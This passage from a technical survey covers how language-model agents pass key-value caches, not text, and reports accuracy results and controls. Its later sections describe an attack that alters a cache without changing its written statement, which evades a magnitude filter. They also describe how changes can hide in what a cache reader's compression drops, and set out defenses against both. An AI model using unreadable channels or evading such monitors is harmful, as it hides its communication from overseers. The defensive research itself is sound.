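Two different models need a learned translation to pass internal states between them. In Cache-to-Cache, or C2C, both models read the same input, and a trained network uses the sender's cache to correct the receiver's. Fu and colleagues found that the raw caches of two Qwen models lay far apart, and that a three-layer network could map one into the region of the other. C2C scored about 3 to 5% higher on average than communication through text.

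A receiver that has already read the input may need little from the sender, though. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *See What I See, Know What I Think* with two copies of Qwen3-4B, whose cache has 288 groups of keys and values. They set most groups to zero and measured accuracy on school maths problems. When the receiver could also see the problem, ten groups gave 88.3% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for the whole cache. Ten groups picked at random did just as well. When the receiver couldn't see the problem, accuracy stayed low with 150 groups and recovered only as the number approached 288.

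Chen and colleagues therefore translate the entire cache:

1. Undo the rotation that marks each key's position in the sender.
2. Pair each receiver layer l with the sender layer at about the same relative depth, round(l × L_S / L_R), where L_S and L_R are the numbers of layers. With 36 layers in the sender and 40 in the receiver, layer 20 of the receiver takes its input from layer 18.
3. Pass each key and value through a small network. Every group in the receiver has its own two networks, one for keys and one for values, and a learned gate that scales the result.
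4. Rotate the new keys to their positions in the receiver.

Training has two phases. In the first, both models read the same text, and the translator learns to reproduce the cache that the receiver computes for itself:

L = Σ (‖K̃ − K‖² + ‖Ṽ − V‖²), summed over layers and groups,

where K̃ and Ṽ are the translated keys and values. In the second, it learns to make the receiver produce good answers, sometimes with the question in view and sometimes without.

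When only the sender had seen the maths problem, translating the cache of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for a 4-billion-parameter one gave 91.4% accuracy, while sending text gave 28.0%. But the cache included the problem itself, and the text contained only what the sender wrote. The receiver scored 82.4% when it worked alone from the problem, as it could have done if the sender had forwarded the problem as text. The translator had also trained on similar problems. On two benchmarks outside its training, where both models saw the question, text did better than translated caches in all six pairings of Qwen3 models on general knowledge and in five of six on medicine. Translated caches did better in all six pairings on a third benchmark, about elementary science.

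### Documents read before the question

Chen and colleagues' most interesting test gives the agents different documents. It uses HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two documents. Agents A and B each read one of those two and some irrelevant ones, without knowing the question. Agent C then gets the question, more irrelevant documents, and the translated caches of A and B, joined end to end.

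The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly, followed by a score for overlapping words. A and B run the first model named, and C runs the second. There were 7,241 questions.

| Models | Text | Translated caches | Single agent with all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion → 4 billion | 23.8 / 30.5 | 56.0 / 70.2 | 35.9 / 47.3 |
| 4 billion → 8 billion | 47.5 / 61.5 | 57.8 / 71.9 | 53.5 / 68.1 |
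| 14 billion → 4 billion | 23.8 / 30.5 | 39.1 / 53.9 | 35.9 / 47.3 |

"Text" here means that A and B forwarded their documents in full, which gave C the same evidence as the single agent. The 4-billion-parameter model still scored 12 points lower, so the arrangement of the documents alone had a large effect. The translator had also trained for 5,000 steps on HotpotQA questions, with model answers guided by the correct ones, while neither text condition had this training. The training may have taught C how to phrase an answer as well as how to read a cache. Training a receiver the same way on forwarded text would show how much of the advantage comes from the caches.

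A and B had no question, so they could not have put an answer or a plan in their caches. They mostly sent their observations, in the form each model had stored them after reading. The first training phase defines a perfect message as the cache C would have computed from the same documents. By the data processing inequality, such a message can't add information beyond what the documents and the sender's training contain. If C does better with caches than with documents, it is because caches are easier for C to use or because C has learned to use them.

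A larger sender didn't help either. The same receiver scored 17 points lower on exact match with caches from the 14-billion-parameter model than with caches from the 8-billion one, which suggests that the quality of the translation matters more than the sender's capability.

### Correcting the receiver's cache instead

A complete cache is large. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers with 8 groups each, and for every token, each group stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, one token takes up about 147 kilobytes, and a 184-token question takes up 27 megabytes. Chen and colleagues estimate 27 to 30 megabytes per message, compared with 3 to 4 kilobytes for text. Sending the cache over the 6-million-bit-per-second link in the earlier road-vehicle example would take at least 36 seconds.

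Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, use a shorter summary. Sender and receiver both know the question, but each has read only part of the evidence. The translator, XKV, condenses each model's cache into one to three summaries per layer and group. It combines the two sets into a small shared memory, and every position in the receiver's cache then uses attention to retrieve its own correction from that memory:

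C_R′ = C_R + ΔC_R.

The corrections start at zero, so an untrained translator leaves the receiver unchanged. Because the combined memory includes the receiver's cache, the translator can use information the receiver already has, which a sender writing a text message can't access. The sender could in principle make its own summaries and transmit only those. With two summaries per group, a model of Qwen3-4B's dimensions would send about 0.3 megabytes, regardless of the document's length.

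Liu and colleagues tested all nine ordered pairings of a Qwen, a Gemma and a Llama model on five sets of questions. XKV averaged 52.4, compared with 48.9 for text and 49.8 for an older translator that summarizes only the sender's cache. Text scored highest on one of the five sets. XKV took less than a sixth as long as text. As in the HotpotQA test, the translator learned from correct answers while the language models stayed frozen.

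### Swapping the message

Higher accuracy doesn't show that the receiver used the content of a latent message, because the extra vectors might help by changing how the model behaves in general. Researchers can test whether the content matters by delivering a message from a different example and seeing whether performance drops.

In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) tested a latent relay on a set of maths problems. With Qwen3-4B, messages raised accuracy by 15.00 points. Messages from the wrong problem still raised it by 8.33 points, so only 6.67 points of the gain depended on the right content.

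Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, also varied whether the receiver needed the sender. In one task, the sender sees a list that links four invented names to four invented words, and the receiver has to say which name goes with a given word. The list is new each time, so the receiver can't know the answer without the sender. In other tasks, the receiver can solve the problem alone. These are the percentages of correct answers with Qwen3-8B as the receiver.

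| System and task | Right cache | Another example's cache | Cache of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, private list | 100.0 | 11.1 | 1.8 |
| LatentMAS, school maths | 93.7 | 93.7 | No clear loss |
| LatentMAS, medical questions | 75.2 | 74.8 | 60.5 |
| KVComm (sends 11 of 36 layers), private list | 31.6 | 22.6 | 24.3 |
| C2C, private list | 23.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 |

LatentMAS transmits private facts almost perfectly. When the receiver didn't need such facts, any advantage of the right cache over a mismatched one was smaller than 2.8 points, the average gain over text that Zou and colleagues report for LatentMAS in this kind of sequential team. On the medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with the wrong patient's cache lowered it by only 0.4. Zeros are therefore a poor control, because the receiver needed a normal-looking cache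 but hardly used its contents.

C2C's translator was trained on pairs of models that read the same text, which makes its failure with the private list less surprising. The failure doesn't undermine C2C's results on shared input.

### Hidden messages between diffusion models

Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, ran similar tests in October on diffusion language models. These models start with a row of masked positions and revise the whole row over several passes, so agents can exchange messages while still revising their answers. Each message consisted of four vectors of 128 numbers, or 8,192 bits.

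In the first of three tasks, two agents each hold some of the links in a chain of facts. In the second, agent 0 knows which of ten codes is wanted and agent 1 has the list of codes, so agent 0 has to send a request and agent 1 has to reply. The third uses science questions with eight options, and each agent has one of the two facts that lead to the answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

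| Task | No message | Right messages | Another example's messages | One late exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of facts | 8.6 | 72.9 | 9.3 | – |
| Request and reply | 9.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| Science questions | 72.6 | 80.8 | 46.8 | 87.8 |

In all three, the receiver depended on the content. Gazzaev and colleagues then changed a single fact on the sender's side without changing the receiver's own input. The receiver switched to the answer that the new fact implied in 72.9% of cases in the chain task and in every case in the request task.

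The timing of the exchanges also mattered. A single exchange at the end was useless when agent 1 needed the request before it could reply, but on the science questions it scored 7 points higher than four rounds of exchange, perhaps because early messages passed on half-formed answers.

The science result may be weaker evidence about shared facts than it seems. Training favored messages that preserved the correct answer's label, so a message could be mostly the sender's guess, which would be a belief. A guess among eight options takes 3 bits, and a sender could write it as one letter. Gazzaev and colleagues didn't compare their messages with text. Each task also needed its own trained adapter, and early attempts to reuse one on a different task brought no detectable benefit.

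### Messages that nobody can read

When agents communicate in text, a person or an ordinary filter can check what one told another. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) show how an attacker can exploit the lack of such a check when agents share caches. In their system, several specialists each hold part of the evidence and send a coordinator a short written statement and a full cache. The coordinator answered 22 of 65 questions correctly with the caches and 15 with text alone. An attacker with access to the coordinator's weights could alter a specialist's cache without changing its statement. This reduced correct answers from 21 to 5, and a filter that looked for caches of unusual magnitude rejected none of the altered ones.

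Brito and Baquero guard against tampering with a digital signature that covers the statement, the cache and the sender's identity. The signature check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 that someone had changed in transit. It does not protect against a specialist that signs its own malicious cache.

Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, put the check inside the cache. The sender shifts some keys and values slightly up or down in a pattern that depends on a secret key and the current input. Before the next agent uses the cache, a verifier with the same secret measures the pattern's strength and raises an alarm if it is too weak. The method detected the pattern in all 1,500 handoffs with no false alarms. It also identified every affected layer in attacks on part of a cache. Accuracy on school maths was 92.4% with the pattern and 92.0% without it.

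This needs an operator who runs every agent and guards the secret, and two robots from rival companies have no such operator. An agent that corrupts its own cache can also mark it with its valid key. Beheshti and Xu say their checks at later handoffs only partly cover this case. Like a signature, the mark is evidence of where a cache came from, not of whether its contents are true.

Reading the contents of a cache requires another trained network. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, built a small one that answers fixed questions about a cache, such as whether it contains a given fact. They compared its answers with what the sender had said publicly. In a simulated exchange, this comparison caught 93.1% of substituted messages with the false-alarm rate set at 5%.

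However, the reader first compresses the cache, so an attacker can hide changes in whatever the compression removes. For example, if the compression kept only the sum of two numbers, an attacker could add 1 to the first and subtract 1 from the second. The reading would stay the same, but the receiver might act differently.

### When text is enough and when a cache is worth sending

Text works with any partner, including the many commercial models whose owners don't expose internal states. It leaves a record that people can search, and it still makes sense after either side updates its model. A cache translator works for only one ordered pair of models and must be retrained if either model is replaced. Text can also fail. In the Collaboration Gap experiments, for instance, two copies of the same model misunderstood each other's coordinates.

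Passing a cache makes the most sense when the sender has read something long that the receiver hasn't, both run the same weights, and they sit on the same server. Moving many megabytes is then easy, the cache needs no translation, and the receiver doesn't have to process the document itself. Cheng and colleagues' private list shows that the facts do reach the receiver. Liu's survey adds two more conditions, that people don't need to see the exchange and that speed matters.

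Jin and colleagues make a stronger claim for caches. They added ten irrelevant sentences to a worked maths solution and asked a second copy of the model to finish it. Accuracy was 47% when the second copy received the solution as text and 93% when it received it as a cache. This gap is hard to reconcile with their own assumption that text and caches have about the same effect on an identical model. A difference in the set-up, such as the order of the instructions, may explain part of it. This would be worth testing, because the same change might make text more robust too.

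A system can also send both the cache and a written statement, as Brito and Baquero's specialists do. People can then read the statement, and a reader like Wang and colleagues' can check the cache against it. But writing the statement uses up some of the time that the cache saved.
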